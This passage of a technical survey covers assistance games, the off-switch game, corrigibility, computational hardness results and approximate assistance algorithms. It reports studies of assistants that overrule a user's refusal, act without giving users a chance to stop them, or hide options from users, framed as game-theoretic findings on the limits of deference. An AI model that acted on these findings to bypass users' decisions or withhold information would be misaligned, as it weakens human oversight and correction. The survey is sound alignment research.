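Neth questions the comparison with the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected reward of a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Some assistants might not meet these conditions. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid free information because the information could mislead it. An assistant that suspects its updating might go wrong can also have good reason to avoid free information. Neth thinks advanced assistants should suspect this, since exact updating is computationally hard and physical systems can malfunction.

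Designers could avoid building assistants that are especially averse to risk. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want assistants that share their attitude. That reply doesn't address an assistant's doubts about its own updating, which designers can't remove by choosing a different theory of rational choice.

His second argument applies even when all of Good's conditions hold. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to her is worth 40.5 if her answer contains no errors. Deferring becomes the worse choice once the error rate is just over 1.2%. Errors could come from a noisy connection, or from Alice misrepresenting what she wants, perhaps even to herself. At a 2% error rate, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice still does no harm, but deferring commits the assistant to doing whatever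 she appears to say. If it could hear her answer and then choose, it would book even after a refusal, because it would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 points to her.

Neth grants that overruling Alice can be reasonable when the assistant has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to let designers avoid having to specify preferences correctly, and now whether the assistant defers depends on whether they specified the prior correctly. The stakes may also be far higher than a hotel bill. In another example, which Neth takes from Russell, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident assistant that slightly doubted people's answers would go ahead without asking them.

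The 2016 paper had shown that user error can outweigh the assistant's uncertainty when it decides whether to defer. Neth's main addition is that an assistant may listen to a user without obeying, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that it will defer. This is less damaging to the weaker claim that an uncertain assistant will defer in many situations where a certain one would not. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since even nearly corrigible behaviour may protect against the most catastrophic outcomes.

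### When each side knows something the other does not

An assistant that knew the user's preferences perfectly could still have a reason to defer, because the user might know a fact about the world that the assistant doesn't. The assistant might also know something the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cover both cases.

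In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0 to do the job, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
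|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide from the version number alone. Running the code yields an average of −1 points on version 1.0 and 2 points on version 2.0, so the user agrees only on version 2.0, and the policy averages 1 point. The best pair of policies averages 1.75 points. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which the user again allows only on version 2.0. Even though both players are rational and share the same reward, the best plan includes running some code without giving the user a chance to stop it.

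Garber and colleagues prove that if the user has all the relevant information the assistant has, the assistant can always defer without losing reward. If the assistant has all of the user's information, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the user the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average reward from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then asks about only one type of code instead of both.

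Enough communication can solve the problem. If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user could allow only the two good combinations, the assistant would always defer, and the average would rise to 2. But when communication is limited, adding to it can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct games where allowing the assistant one more possible message turns it from always asking to almost never asking.

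These policies by definition earn the user the highest possible reward, but Garber and colleagues argue that a formal reward may leave out part of what people care about, and that an assistant that avoids its off switch to maximise such a reward may not be serving them. They leave open how often cases like the file example arise in practice.

An assistant can also influence the user's decision by controlling what the user sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the user more information.

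In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. Installing a version that works with the user's other software earns 1 point, and anything else earns 0. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but it can only hide entries from the list and cannot send a message. Its best policy is to hide every incompatible version, so that whichever one the user picks will work.

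Emmons and colleagues reconcile hiding versions from the user with the rule that more information never hurts by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. A user who knows the policy can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not reveal. The researchers prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. The assistant does not need to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can send the user unlimited messages that take no time or effort. Real messages take time to read, though, and users can misunderstand them.

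These guarantees depend on the user following their half of an optimal pair of strategies. If the user simply picks the best option on display, the assistant may gain by disguising the options to find out what the user prefers. It may also gain by simplifying a choice that the user might get wrong. Suppose one setting of a command is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 earns 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they often choose wrongly when they know that only 1 point is at stake.

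In all these cases the assistant interferes for the user's benefit, but the user may have no way to tell. Someone who sees a list of three CUDA versions cannot know whether the assistant left out the others because they were unavailable or incompatible, or for a worse reason. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

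## Why exact solutions are out of reach

The letter example has only three actions and two intents, so anyone can find the best policy by filling in a table. But the same definition of an assistance game also covers problems that no computer could solve in the lifetime of the universe. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A problem is *tractable* if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows as a polynomial in its size, such as the square or the cube. Exponential growth is far worse, because each extra item multiplies the work.

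### What a hardness result means

For planning problems, the usual question is whether any policy earns at least some target reward. The size of the problem is the length of the tables that list its states, probabilities and rewards. Four classes of problem matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer.
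- **PSPACE** contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP** contains those where a proposed solution may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time.

Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe the same of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

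These worst-case results are evidence that no algorithm can solve every instance quickly and exactly. Typical instances may still be easy, and a nearly optimal policy may take little computation to find. The letter example is an instance of a PSPACE-complete problem.

### Two players with private information

The assistance game is a kind of *decentralised POMDP* (Dec-POMDP), a game in which several agents share a reward but each acts only on its own observations. In 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

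Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can cover an n-by-n grid, subject to rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the game, each player sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The players lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles for neighbouring squares that break the rules. Neither knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if they agree beforehand on a tile for every square, which means solving the puzzle.

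The game reveals the squares one binary digit at a time, so a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes only 40 steps, while the players' plan has more than a million entries. Doubling the length of the grid's sides adds four steps and quadruples the number of entries. The players have to settle the whole plan together, rather than one situation at a time as a single decision-maker could, because the right tile for one player depends on what the other would do in situations the first cannot see.

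### The coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that assistance games avoid this level of difficulty. They use a construction from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, which replaces the players with an imaginary *coordinator*. The coordinator sees only what both players see. In an assistance game, that means the state and everyone's past actions, but not θ. One step of the letter game then works like this:

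1. The coordinator gives the user a rule that covers every intent, such as "type 'fix the spelling' if you want proofreading, and 'rewrite it' if you want a rewrite". It also gives the assistant an action.
2. The user applies the rule to their own θ, and both players act.
3. The coordinator sees what the user did. Since it knows the rule, it can update its belief about θ with Bayes' rule.

Only the coordinator makes decisions, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match the reward of any pair of policies. The reduction to a POMDP also explains their earlier result that the assistant can discard the history once it has updated its belief, because the coordinator can choose its actions from the belief alone.

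In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would have to track everything each player might have seen privately. A player who receives one of ten private signals at each step could have any of 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information and never changes, so the number of hidden states stays the same however long the game lasts.

The reduction moves much of the difficulty into the coordinator's choice of action, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Each action combines a rule for the user with an action for the assistant. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count these combinations as

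|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

The first factor is the number of ways to assign one user action to each value of θ. In the cooking game, each player has four possible actions, so with two recipes the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 actions to choose from at each step, and with ten recipes it would have about 4.2 million. Ten user actions and twenty values of θ give 10²⁰ assignments for every action the assistant could take. Exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of coordinator actions, so Malik and colleagues conclude that this approach works only for very small games.

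### One decision-maker with partial information

Solving a POMDP would be hard even if the coordinator had few actions. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning is P-complete when the decision-maker sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete when it sees only part of the state.

Memory is less of a problem than time, as a simple search shows. Suppose an assistant has three possible actions and the user has three possible replies. Each round multiplies the number of possible conversations by nine, giving about 10¹⁹ after 20 rounds. The assistant can go through them one at a time, storing only the current conversation and a few running totals, but this will take a very long time.

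According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, there is probably no way, in the worst case, to carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Training a chatbot is a form of advance computation, so if they are right, no amount of training could produce a system that responds quickly and is exactly optimal on every problem of this kind.

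How hard a POMDP is depends on what the decision-maker observes. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, combine older results with their own to cover several cases with a fixed number of steps:

| What the decision-maker observes at each step | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The whole state | P |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Either the whole state or nothing, at random | NP-complete |
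| Ambiguous signals, in a world with no randomness after the start | NP-complete |
| Ambiguous signals, with some chance of seeing the whole state | PSPACE-complete |
| Ambiguous signals | PSPACE-complete |

A decision-maker that sees either the whole state or nothing at each step only needs to remember the last state it saw, when it saw it and what time it is now. Such a plan is short enough to write down and check. Ambiguous signals, however, combine into exponentially many histories, each of which may need a different response. Occasionally seeing the whole state does not remove the worst case, because the plan must also work if that never happens. Remarks such as "I'm worried it sounds rude" are ambiguous signals, so conversation is one of the hard cases in this table.

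Bovy and colleagues note that, without a limit on the number of steps, whether some policy reaches a target discounted reward is *undecidable* for POMDPs in general. No algorithm can always answer the question, however long it runs. This matters less in practice because the discount factor makes distant rewards negligible. If γ is 0.9 and no step earns or loses more than 10 points, rewards after the first 88 steps change the total by less than 0.01 points. An algorithm can ignore those later rewards and still calculate the best achievable reward to within 0.01 points.

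Even undiscounted problems can be more manageable when the hidden quantity never changes. In *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, Bordais and Raskin (2026) study a decision-maker who sees the state but does not know which of several environments it is in. The environment is drawn once from a known prior. An assistance POMDP has the same structure if the user responds only to the current state and θ.

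In one of Bordais and Raskin's examples, a player must guess which card is doubled in a deck with two copies of one card and one of another, after drawing cards and returning each before the next draw. No finite number of draws makes the player certain, but enough of them bring the chance of a correct guess as close to 1 as the player likes. For goals such as eventually reaching a winning state, they give an algorithm that approximates the best chance of success to any precision. Most such questions are undecidable for general POMDPs, because a changing state can become uncertain again, while uncertainty about a fixed environment does not grow over time.

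### A hidden goal is enough

The problem is still intractable even though θ is fixed. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied an assistant that sees the whole state and all the user's actions but not the user's goal. The user follows a fixed policy, so there is no coordinator choosing from an enormous set of rules. They proved that finding the assistant's best policy is still PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic effect.

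The proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem. Take the statement "for every x there is a y such that both 'x or y' and 'not x or not y' are true", where x and y can each be true or false:

1. Each of the two clauses becomes a possible goal, and the user secretly picks one at random.
2. The user sets x by tossing a coin.
3. The assistant sees x and sets y.
4. The assistant earns 1 point if the user's clause is true and 0 otherwise.

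The assistant does not know which clause counts, so it can be sure of the point only if it makes both true. It can do so by setting y to the opposite of x. If a single y had to work for every x, the assistant would have to set y before the coin toss and could average only 0.75 points. In general, the assistant can earn exactly 1 point on average if and only if the formula is true. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete when they have many alternating variables, so finding the assistant's best policy is at least as hard.

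The user's coin tosses are the only source of randomness after the start, and they make this problem harder than a POMDP with no such randomness, which is only NP-complete.

Fern and colleagues call the problems their proof produces "quite pathological". The user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late, whereas someone who wants a letter rewritten will usually show it. The proof can also depend on tiny differences in reward. With 100 clauses and 30 coin tosses, a false formula might leave just one clause unsatisfied in one sequence of tosses, which lowers the assistant's average reward by less than a hundred-billionth of a point, too little for any user to notice. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against a fast algorithm that is always exactly optimal, but much weaker evidence that good assistance is hard. Fern and colleagues then defined a narrower class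 of problems, helper-action models, in which simple methods come with guarantees.

Dropping the prior would not make planning easier either. A designer who distrusts every choice of prior might look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across possible intents. Bovy and colleagues report that this version is also PSPACE-complete. If the assistant may use only the current state and the time, the problem is as hard as determining whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real-number solution, which puts it in a class between NP and PSPACE.

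### Counting a conversation

So far, the input has included the tables describing the problem, and the complexity classes measure the work relative to the length of those tables. In a conversation, the tables would be too large to write down. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible messages of twenty tokens, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

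A coordinator would have to choose a rule that assigns one message to each intent. There are about 10¹⁸⁸ such rules with two intents and about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ with twenty. In the conversational assistance game of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the state also includes the history of the conversation, and ten messages of this length can form about 10⁹⁴⁰ histories. Even if the assistant knew the user's intent, which would turn the problem into a plain Markov decision process, a polynomial-time algorithm would be useless because its running time would be polynomial in the length of a table with 10⁹⁴⁰ rows.

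Nearly all these messages are gibberish, and many of the others mean the same thing. Even if only one in 10⁸⁰ were worth considering, 10¹⁴ would remain. An assistant therefore has to choose from a small sample of messages, or group them by meaning, before it can plan. Either shortcut may leave out the best question, and the guarantee of an exact solution applies only to the simplified game.

### Where the work goes

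"Intractable" can refer to several different costs, and a method that reduces one may leave the others unchanged.

An assistant first has to represent its belief, which takes one probability per intent if the list of intents is short. If θ consists of 30 separate yes-or-no preferences, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Treating the preferences as independent reduces this to 30 numbers, but evidence makes them dependent. Suppose a user chooses an expensive JetBlue flight. If the assistant then learns that the user dislikes high prices, it becomes more likely that the user likes JetBlue, and 30 separate probabilities cannot represent that link. Intents written in ordinary language cannot be listed completely.

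Updating the belief takes little computation by comparison if the list is short and the user model is available. With twenty intents, the update takes twenty multiplications and a rescaling. Computing the user model itself can take far more, because the sum in the Boltzmann formula has about 10⁹⁴ terms for a typed message. A language model avoids that sum by giving probabilities one token at a time, so it can compute a message's probability under a stated intent in twenty steps. Those probabilities may not match real users' behavior.

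The PSPACE results describe the difficulty of planning. The assistant must consider what each action might reveal, what it would do next in each case, and what that might reveal in turn. Even a perfect belief would not remove the need for this planning, because a belief gives the probability of each intent but not the value of asking a question.

The remaining difficulty is learning the model from data. Fern and colleagues point out that an assistant usually starts without accurate knowledge of the user's policy or of how common each goal is. If every conversation ended with the user revealing their goal, developers could count how often people with each goal took each action, but often nobody records the goal.

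Suppose the developers of the letter assistant know that 40% of users want a rewrite, and 30% of all users in their logs say they are worried about sounding rude. The logs fit the earlier user model, in which 10% of users who want proofreading and 60% of those who want a rewrite say this. They fit equally well if the rates are 40% for proofreading and 15% for a rewrite, but then the remark lowers the probability of a rewrite from 0.4 to 0.2 instead of raising it to 0.8. More logs of the same kind would never show which rates are right, but the developers could learn more by following each user through the conversation to see which result they accept.

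Researchers call a problem with a hidden, fixed goal and an unknown model a *latent MDP*. In the worst case, the number of conversations needed to learn even a nearly optimal policy grows exponentially with the number of goals. Faster computers would not solve this, because the shortage is of data. Fern and colleagues reduce the data needed by having the assistant start with the assumption that users are close to rational and adjust it as it observes each user. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the assistant learns faster because the designer supplies some of what it would otherwise have to learn.

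### How much people and assistants must say

The need to communicate limits even agents with unlimited computing power. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much information a group of people and AI systems must exchange to agree on a set of objectives.

Each agent in this model has its own prior over the possible states of a task, and may have private information about which state is true. An objective gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages about the scores they expect and update their beliefs. They agree on an objective when, with probability greater than 1 − δ, no two agents' expected scores differ by more than ε. For example, a user and an assistant might begin with different estimates of how good a rewritten letter would be, and talk until their estimates differ by no more than 0.05.

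Nayebi proves that, with M objectives and N agents, some cases require at least

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits of communication, up to a constant factor. This holds for every method of exchanging messages. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

The number of possible states, D, enters when the agents start with different priors. For a class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first establish a common prior, the bound rises to

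M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε))

where ν measures how far apart the priors are at the start. D can be enormous, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. Nayebi also gives a method by which the agents always reach agreement, using a number of messages that grows in proportion to D.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives. The formula supports the claim of intractability only if the number of values, M, is enormous, for instance if every possible state needs its own objective. With a few hundred values, growth proportional to M is manageable. The number of people, N, may be a bigger obstacle because the bound grows with N². However, the bound requires every pair of agents to agree, and an assistant serving a thousand users does not need them to agree with one another.

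Agents with limited computing power do much worse. For two agents who share a prior and need only agree to within 0.5, half the time, Nayebi's formula gives far more computing steps than there are atoms in the universe. But this is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that every method is this slow. A more informative result is that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling need about a million samples to discover that their priors differ, if they differ only about an event with a probability of one in a million. An assistant could therefore appear to agree with its user in ordinary cases and still be wrong about a rare and possibly dangerous one.

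For a basic assistance game, these bounds are mild. The shared prior makes ν zero, so D disappears from the formula. With two players and one reward function, agreement to within 0.01 requires about seven bits, multiplied by a constant. The assistant may need less, because it only has to know enough to act well. A user can identify one of twenty intents by answering five yes-or-no questions. The larger bounds matter when the shared prior is unrealistic, as when a designer is wrong about what users want, or when many people must agree on what an assistant should do.

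When asking the user carries only a small penalty, an assistant loses little by not planning perfectly. In Fern and colleagues' proof, the user cannot tell the assistant which clause matters. Suppose instead that the assistant can ask one question, at a penalty of c points, and get a complete and accurate answer. If it asks and then does the right job, no policy can beat it by more than c points, because even an assistant that knew θ from the start would avoid only that penalty. In the letter example, asking earns 9 points, and the most anyone could earn is 10. This argument works only if the user knows what they want and can say it in terms the assistant understands, and the assistant can do the job once it knows.

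## Cheaper algorithms and what they guarantee

When one question cannot resolve all of an assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants, the assistant can use a fast algorithm instead of exact planning. Several such algorithms are proven to perform well, but each proof depends on extra assumptions about the user or the task, and those assumptions fit some assistants much better than others.

### Help that the user can ignore

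Fern and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that bad help does no harm. In their *helper-action model*, every action the user might take has a matching helper action, such as opening the door the user is about to walk through or offering a shortcut to a folder. The assistant chooses one helper action before each user action. If the matching user action suits the user's goal, the user takes it and the assistant earns 1 point. Otherwise the user carries on as if no help had come. The model assumes that users are competent on their own and accept every suggestion that suits their goal.

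Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, because chance events in the environment can replace the user's coin tosses in the earlier proof. However, a simple rule comes close to the best possible result. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done. For each possible suggestion, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the suggestion suits, then makes the suggestion with the highest total. Fern and colleagues call the rule *myopic* because it scores only the next suggestion, without counting what the assistant might learn from the response.

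An assistant that knew the goal would have every suggestion accepted, so regret here is the number of suggestions the user refuses. With the myopic rule, expected regret is at most

Σ P(g)·log₂(1/P(g))

where P(g) is the prior probability of goal g. This sum is the *entropy* of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty. The bound holds because every refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals on the list:

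1. Suppose the refused suggestion suited goals with half or more of the remaining probability. All of them leave the list, because a user with one of those goals would have accepted.
2. Suppose it suited goals with less than half. Every alternative had an equal or lower total, including the action the user took instead, and only goals that suit that action stay on the list.
3. After n refusals, the remaining probability is therefore at most (1/2)ⁿ. The true goal is still on the list, so its prior probability is no higher than that, and n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over all goals gives the entropy.

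Someone looking for one of 1,000 equally likely folders will refuse at most nine suggestions, however many steps the search takes. If half of all searches end in the same folder and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999, the average number of refusals is at most six. No rule could do much better than this bound in every case. Fern and colleagues give an example in which the user works down a tree of equally likely two-way choices, so any suggestion fails half the time. With n goals, expected regret is then at least (log₂ n)/2.

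A wrong prior weakens the bound by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the assumed one. An assistant that treats all goals as equally likely gets at most log₂ of the number of goals in refusals. If the designer gives the true goal a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

The problem is easier still if each goal leaves the user only one acceptable action in every situation, because the myopic rule is then exactly optimal on average. If the environment also has no randomness, a polynomial-time algorithm can minimise the worst-case number of refusals. This worst-case problem becomes NP-complete when users may have a fixed number of equally good actions, such as two routes to the same room.

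The letter assistant violates the central assumption, since an unwanted rewrite loses 10 points. Showing the rewrite beside the original and letting the user accept or reject it comes much closer to the model, although reading it still takes time. The strict list of goals is also fragile, because a user who overlooks a good suggestion permanently removes their real goal from the list. For practical systems, Fern and colleagues instead update a probability for every goal with Bayes' rule, but they have no comparable bound for that method. In their experiments, looking further ahead improved results only slightly and took much more computation. Those assistants could not ask questions, and planning ahead is likely to matter more for assistants that can.

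### Calculating the user's best action

The helper-action model fixes how the user behaves. The coordinator in the previous section can find policies in which the user also teaches, but it has to choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules for the user. Malik and colleagues remove this factor without giving up optimality.

Their method plans backwards from the last step. A *conditional plan* σ consists of an assistant action aᴿ to take now and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action the user might take. By the time the planner reaches the current step, it has already calculated how much every follow-up plan is worth under every θ. Since the user knows θ, the planner can look up the user's best action for each θ separately, instead of trying every rule that covers all of them:

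α_σ(s, θ) = r(s, θ) + γ·max over aᴴ of [Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)·α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)]

Here α_σ(s, θ) is the total reward that plan σ earns from state s if the user's parameters are θ, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The assistant averages these values over its belief and follows the plan with the highest average. The usual POMDP update has no maximum over user actions, because in that update the user's behaviour is a fixed part of the environment.

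With ten recipes and four user actions, the new update makes 40 comparisons for each plan and kitchen state, instead of trying about a million rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. To allow for users who make mistakes, a designer can replace the maximum with an average weighted by the Boltzmann formula, or by any other model in which the user's choices depend on the values of the actions.

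In the cooking game with two ingredients, the times to find the optimal policy were:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The change also improves approximate methods. Malik and colleagues tested a tree search that estimates the value of each action by simulating many games. With four recipes and four ingredients, the modified search reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the original.

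The modified update removes the exponential growth with the number of intents, but not with the number of user actions. Every conditional plan needs a follow-up for each user action, so with ten possible follow-up plans and four user actions, there are 10,000 ways to fill in v. Consistent with this, adding ingredients slowed both exact methods much more than adding recipes did. If the user can type any message, the planner cannot write down even one complete plan. Learned approximations, such as AssistanceZero, avoid writing out complete plans but have no proof of optimality.

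The optimality proof also assumes a user who foresees how the assistant will respond. Malik and colleagues simulated users with and without this foresight and paired each with assistants trained on four different user models. The pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the user anticipated the assistant. When the user cooked as if alone, the pairs succeeded about 70% of the time if the user made no mistakes and about 40% if the user was Boltzmann-rational. The user model used in training made much less difference, with average success between 66% and 77% for all four. Improving the assistant's algorithm therefore has limited benefit if users do not act in ways that show it what they want.

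In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with one robot that expected teaching and one that did not, and the researchers told them which was which. The two robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the one that expected teaching did significantly better with five, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. However, each game lasted only two steps, and ten participants had a technical background.

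### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

Malik and colleagues calculate both policies before the game begins. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a user and an assistant who have to develop a shared convention as they play. In each of T rounds, the user has one of N intents, which may change between rounds, and takes one of M_H actions. The assistant sees the action but not the intent, and gives one of M_A responses. Both then see their shared reward, which is between 0 and 1.

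Their measure of success is *assistance regret*:

α·(total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

With α = 1, the benchmark is everything the best pair would have earned. A lower α sets an easier target.

Suppose the letter assistant has only two buttons, which mean nothing at first, and three possible responses. Six intents occur equally often, and a response earns 1 point if it serves the user's intent:

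| User wants to fix | Proofread | Light edit | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Punctuation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grammar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Structure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A user policy assigns one of two buttons to each of six intents, so there are 2⁶ = 64 user policies. An assistant policy assigns one of three responses to each button, so there are 3² = 9 assistant policies, which makes 576 pairs. In general, with N intents, M_H user actions and M_A responses, there are M_H^N·M_A^(M_H) pairs. With 20 intents, ten user actions and ten responses, there are 10³⁰.

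The search is manageable because the assistant's strategy determines the user's. Once each button has a response, the user presses the button with the best one. The search therefore only needs to choose a set of button–response pairs, with at most one response per button. The larger game has only 100 pairs to choose from.

The value of a set also has diminishing returns, a property called *submodularity*. Adding "proofread" serves three intents if the assistant offers nothing yet, but only one more if it already offers "light edit". Efficient algorithms can approximately maximise functions of this kind, but choosing the option that adds the most value at each step may miss the optimum. In the example, that approach picks "light edit" first because it serves four intents, and a second option brings the total to five, while "proofread" and "redraft" together serve all six.

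Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more careful algorithm. It first gives every combination a weight between 0 and 1, as if the assistant could divide each button among several responses. This turns the search into a smooth optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. The algorithm then uses the weights to pick one response per button at random.

The loss comes from the random step. Suppose k buttons each have a weight of 1/k on a response that serves some intent. In the weighted problem, that intent counts as fully served. If the algorithm picks a response for each button independently, all k picks miss with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as k grows. At least one button therefore serves the intent with probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, which is the α in the guarantees. In the button example, this means that at least about 3.8 of the six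 intents are served on average.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with mistakes only when the correct answer is "yes", and most researchers doubt that it includes all of NP. The proof uses a larger version of the button game. The *maximum coverage problem* is to pick k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. If each element becomes an intent, each set a response, and the user has k buttons, the best assistant policy solves the coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections where k sets cover everything from those where no k sets cover much more than 63%. An efficient learner with a better factor could distinguish the two cases, because one could run it on random intents for long enough and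 check whether any of its policies covered more than the second case allows.

This result depends on the user having too few signals. If the user had a separate button for every intent, and pressing one did not affect the reward, the user and assistant could assign one button to each intent without losing any reward.

The user and assistant also have to find matching policies without choosing them together. In the proposed method, the user runs the optimisation and follows the user's half of the current solution. For each user action, the assistant runs a separate learning program that tries out responses and observes the reward. The assistant has to learn new responses whenever the user's solution changes, so the method relies on an optimiser that seldom changes its solution. Assistance regret with α = 1 − 1/e then grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the two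 also agree on a code beforehand, the user can announce each change by encoding the assistant's new policy in a series of actions. This improves the rate to T^(1/2), which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

To make the bound on average regret per round ten times smaller, the first method needs 10,000 times as many rounds, and the second needs 100 times as many. Both bounds also grow with the number of actions. With ten user actions and ten responses, the first bound is about 100·T^(3/4), taking the unknown constant as 1 and ignoring logarithms. Regret can never exceed 0.63·T, so this bound is informative only after about 600 million rounds. With the shared code, the bound becomes informative after about 100,000 rounds.

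The run time is polynomial in the number of possible user actions, but if users can type any message of twenty tokens, the assistant needs 10⁹⁴ separate learning programs. The method suits a short menu of commands better, or messages that another program has grouped by meaning.

The proof requires users to run the prescribed optimiser, which people will not do. It also requires the sequence of intents to be fixed before play begins, which rules out users whose wishes change in response to the assistant. If an adversary could choose each intent after seeing the earlier rounds, it could use three intents and two buttons to force an average loss of at least 1/6 of a point per round forever. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed intent, which is the usual situation in a conversation.

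### Resolving the goal in one step

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* covers longer tasks, but only those where the user's next action can reveal the goal completely. Its algorithm builds four models in turn:

1. A user who acts as if alone.
2. A literal assistant that expects this user.
3. A user who anticipates the literal assistant.
4. A pragmatic assistant that expects the user in step 3.

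The last of these is the assistant that people would actually work with. The algorithm avoids planning over beliefs by assuming that the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards. It can then compute future rewards by solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal. Once it has these rewards, its run time is proportional to |Θ|·|Aᴴ|·|Aᴿ|.

This shortcut is exact in games that the paper calls *action-separable*. In these games, no action is best for two different goals when the user evaluates actions in step 3, and choosing the action that reveals the goal loses no reward. The resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole task and earns as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The algorithm checks both conditions as it runs and reports when they fail.

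The paper tests the method on a simulated block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the user and robot each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A. A user who wants A and acts as if alone always places a block at the side, while one who wants B does so half the time. After a side placement, the literal robot's probability of A rises to only 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and builds B. If the user starts on top instead, the robot places its block at the side and again builds B, so a user who wants A cannot get it.

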